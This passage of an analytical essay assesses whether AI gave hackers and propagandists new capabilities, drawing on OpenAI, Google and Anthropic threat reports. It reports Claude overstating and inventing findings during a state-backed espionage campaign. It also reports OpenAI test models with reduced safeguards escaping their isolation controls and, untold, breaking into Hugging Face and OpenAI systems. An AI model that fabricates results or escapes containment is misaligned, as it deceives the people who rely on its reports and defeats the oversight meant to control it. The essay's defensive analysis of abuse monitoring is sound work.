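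Two other cases come closer to doing that. In an operation that OpenAI described in February 2026, some AI-written social media posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. The second case is "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed together with "Dark Clark". Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles, pitch them to editors under seven invented names, and generate batches of social media comments. They placed almost 100 articles. OpenAI rated the article campaign Category 4 and the comments Category 2. The operators used AI for both, so AI alone can't explain the difference.

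AI may still have helped the articles get published. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was "above and beyond just being a shortcut" for the Iranians, because it gave them prose that legitimate outlets would accept. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce such prose a few years ago. This is the best objection to treating AI as a mere convenience in propaganda. An editor may reject an article that isn't in fluent English, even though fluency makes little difference to a comment that nobody sees.

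OpenAI finds the same pattern in the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed, where those that place content in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. If it measures reach by the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, because pickup by mainstream media puts an operation in Category 4.

The scale is also of little use for assessing operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and quotes Anthropic, which called in April 2025 for ways to assess operations that build relationships and join communities instead of chasing viral posts. AI can supply conversation at low cost, as it did with the fake receptionist in "Date Bait". An influence operation that used the same method could win over many people one at a time and still be placed in a low category.

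## The case against: speed as a capability, limited sight and later attacks

### Speed and scale

A human con artist could have done everything the chatbot in "Date Bait" did, but not for everyone who clicked on the ads. That is a new capability if we measure what an attacker can do in a month, but not if we measure what the attacker can do to one target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group sends 1,000 phishing emails a month, all in English, and 1 recipient in 100 gives up a password. The group gets 10 passwords. With a language model, it uses the same method but sends 10,000 emails a month in five languages. If the success rate holds, it gets 100 passwords. If the emails get worse, it still gets more than 10 as long as the rate stays above 1 in 1,000. UTA0388, the Chinese-language phishing group, seems to have traded quality for volume in roughly this way.

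The damage can also grow faster than the volume. If the defenders in this example have time to deal with 20 stolen passwords a month, they can handle all of the first 10 but only a fifth of the later 100. The group has also gained the ability to attack people who read only the four added languages, whom it could not reach before.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that APT45, a North Korean hacking group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Each item in the resulting arsenal was ordinary, but Google judged that the arsenal as a whole would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".

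OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, reports that ChatGPT receives over 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. If the October report's ratio of scam checks to scam uses still held, and if it was based on messages, scammers were sending ChatGPT at least 5 million messages a month.

OpenAI's best reply is that it granted the gains in speed and scale and denied only that its models gave attackers new kinds of attack. The difference matters to defenders because a new kind of attack may need a new defense. If the same phishing email just arrives ten times as often, the filters and login checks that stopped it before should still stop most copies, and the remedy is more of the same defenses.

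That is a fair reading of the report. But OpenAI concedes a gain without measuring it, so it would have reached the same finding whether the group in the invented example sent twice as many emails or a hundred times as many.

### Limited sight

OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and it can report only the abuse it catches. It acknowledged that it could not verify anything the Russian-speaking malware developer did outside ChatGPT or tell which service had produced the newsreader in the Stop News videos. It also called its chapter on China a "limited snapshot" of how people there use different AI models.

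The objection is most serious when threat actors use several companies' models. Suppose a group uses ChatGPT to translate emails and tidy code, but does something new with a model it runs on its own computers. OpenAI would see the translating and tidying, and conclude that the group was using AI only for routine tasks. OpenAI's view would be more misleading for groups that took more care to keep their new work off ChatGPT.

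A case OpenAI described in February 2026 shows how much can happen out of its sight. In mid-October 2025, about a week after the October report came out, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister later that month. She had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user wanted to spread negative comments about her, send politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and stir up anger about the cost of living and American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

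The user called this kind of work "cyber special operations". Other status reports the user brought to ChatGPT described 300 operators in a single province, equivalent teams elsewhere, thousands of accounts, and locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Some of the work involved no chatbot. Operators had reportedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements were illegal, and had forged US county court documents.

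OpenAI could not prove or disprove all of this, but it found traces of the Takaichi campaign. From late October, accounts on several platforms posted memes and a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". The status report had named the hashtag, and the memes did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI knew where to look only because the user had used ChatGPT for the paperwork. If the user had been more careful, OpenAI would have seen only a refused request, and the case would have looked like a success for its safeguards.

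Still, OpenAI's findings don't suggest that threat actors were hiding a breakthrough. As of late November, none of the campaign's videos on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. In a wider tally, the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 (0.3 percent) received more than 300 shares or comments. Many of the tactics were also old. In 2023, US prosecutors accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts against dissidents and breaking into their livestreams. The claim that goes furthest beyond the October report is that the teams used AI systematically to monitor and profile people. The users in that report had only asked for help with proposals for such monitoring.

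OpenAI can also point out that another company has reached the same conclusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that neither government-backed hackers nor propagandists had yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities". Google watches a different set of accounts, so its agreement is some independent support. But both companies could easily miss what hackers do with models that the hackers run themselves. OpenAI has since conceded in the April plan that "no single lab will have the full picture", and it called for AI companies to share signs of abuse faster. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI wrote that it expects misuse for hacking "may be viable from any frontier model in the industry".

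### The privacy cost of seeing more

OpenAI could catch more abuse by watching conversations more closely. But because of the gray zone, it would have to follow what people ask across whole accounts, and nearly all of those people have done nothing wrong.

If threat actors are rare, even an accurate screening system will flag far more innocent people than threat actors. In April 2026 OpenAI put its weekly users at more than 900 million. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of them, or 9,000 people, is a threat actor, and a screening system catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. These rates are invented, and the system is probably better than any real one. It would flag about 8,900 threat actors and about 900,000 innocent people. OpenAI would then have to read the conversations of about a hundred innocent people for each threat actor it found, or ban accounts without reading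 them.

Closer monitoring would also flag some innocent groups more than others, such as security researchers, who write code that looks like malware, and dissidents, who ask about surveillance. The most capable threat actors could respond by moving to models they run themselves. Ordinary users would then lose privacy, while OpenAI might see less of the threat actors it most wants to monitor.

OpenAI responds by matching its monitoring to the risk. Under the April plan, people who want its more permissive hacking tools must accept identity checks and closer monitoring, while general users get automated safeguards. As a second layer of monitoring, OpenAI later compares possible misuse with outside intelligence. This seems more sensible than treating everyone as a suspect, but OpenAI promises to preserve privacy only "where appropriate" and does not explain when it considers that appropriate.

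### Later attacks

The third objection is that the October 2025 finding was out of date within a month of publication. On 5 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that adversaries were no longer using AI just for productivity and had begun deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations".

Its main example was PROMPTSTEAL, which a Russian government-backed group had used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL requested its commands from a language model while it was running, rather than carrying them in its code as ordinary malware does. Google had not seen malware do that in a live operation before. The model was Qwen, from a Chinese company, so OpenAI had no account to ban.

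However, Google used "novel" to describe how the malware worked, while OpenAI used it to describe what attackers could achieve. PROMPTSTEAL copied documents and collected information about the victim's computer, as spyware has done for decades. Two of the five malware families Google listed were still experimental. If OpenAI had found PROMPTSTEAL among its own users, it would have had trouble reporting no new tactics, but it could still have argued that the attackers had gained no new capability.

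#### Anthropic's espionage case

A bigger challenge came later that month from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025, about three weeks before OpenAI's report. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

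Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to break in and which data to take. In one sequence of tasks, Claude worked for one to four hours and a human for two to ten minutes. But Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

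These hackers had built a new workflow around AI, while OpenAI said the threat actors it banned had not. The two companies' accounts of capabilities are closer than they first appear. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and Anthropic says their own programming "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities".

Anthropic, though, was alarmed by this and argued that the ability to attack increasingly comes from coordinating ordinary tools, with little need for technical innovation. If that is right, OpenAI used the wrong test when it asked whether its models had given hackers anything they could not find publicly.

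#### What outsiders can check

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, some people in the field thought it confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking, while others found it misleading. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack that other defenders can search for in their own systems. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* identifies these indicators as the main detail missing from Anthropic's report. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's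 *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

The complaint about off-the-shelf techniques is weak, because Anthropic says the same thing. The missing indicators matter more, because other organizations could have used them to look for the same intruders and help confirm that the campaign took place. The indicators would not have shown how autonomous it was, though, because the address of a hacker's server looks the same whether a person or a program is using it. The figure of 80 to 90 percent comes from Anthropic's analysis of activity on its own systems, and outsiders would need those records to test it.

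The October 2025 report has the same weakness. OpenAI says it shared indicators with partners, but it included none in the three hacking chapters. Readers can compare the chapter on the phishing group with what Volexity and Proofpoint found, but they have only OpenAI's account of the Russian-speaking developer. A company that sells AI models also has an interest in finding that they gave criminals nothing new, though it may also get attention from a dramatic story about what they can do.

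#### The first AI-built zero-day

Google's assessment of hackers changed between February and May 2026. In the May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a previously unknown flaw) that it believes someone developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a mass scale. Google worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan and thinks it may have stopped them in time. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems, but only for an attacker who already had a valid password. Google saw no comparable breakthrough in influence operations.

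This case bears most directly on OpenAI's standard of what is publicly available. If a model found the flaw, which nobody had reported, the criminals got something from it that was not in any manual, even though getting past a login check is an old goal. Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. That is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw. Google did not think the model was its own, Gemini, and did not name another.

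#### What OpenAI said in 2026

OpenAI's own statements also became more alarming. In the April plan, OpenAI wrote that malicious actors were using AI to "scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". Scaling attacks fits the October 2025 account, but lowering barriers to entry goes further, because it lets people do things they could not do before.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies issued a joint warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. In October, OpenAI published a set of policy proposals, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which warns that AI can help malicious actors steal passwords and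 exploit software flaws. It describes the present as a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage.

The same document describes an incident in OpenAI's internal hacking tests. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the tests, and the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. No threat actor was involved, but the incident shows that OpenAI's models could by then carry out real intrusions.

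On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to a small group of approved customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. An earlier OpenAI model had produced 166 exploits in a July study. OpenAI rates the new model's hacking abilities "Critical" on its own risk scale, up from "High" for its predecessor, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

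An attacker using such a model would clearly get more from it than from public sources. A year earlier, OpenAI could point to what its models had not added to attackers' abilities. With its strongest hacking model, it now has to rely on keeping threat actors from getting access.

OpenAI's best reply is that its claim concerned its own models and the cases it had in October 2025. The later evidence involves other companies' models, an unidentified model, or OpenAI models released since then. OpenAI also said at the time that it expected attackers to adapt and innovate. This is a good defense of the report, but it works less well for the web page, which was worded more broadly. Google had identified PROMPTSTEAL four months before that page went up, and Anthropic had detected GTG-1002 three weeks before, though it had not yet made the case public.
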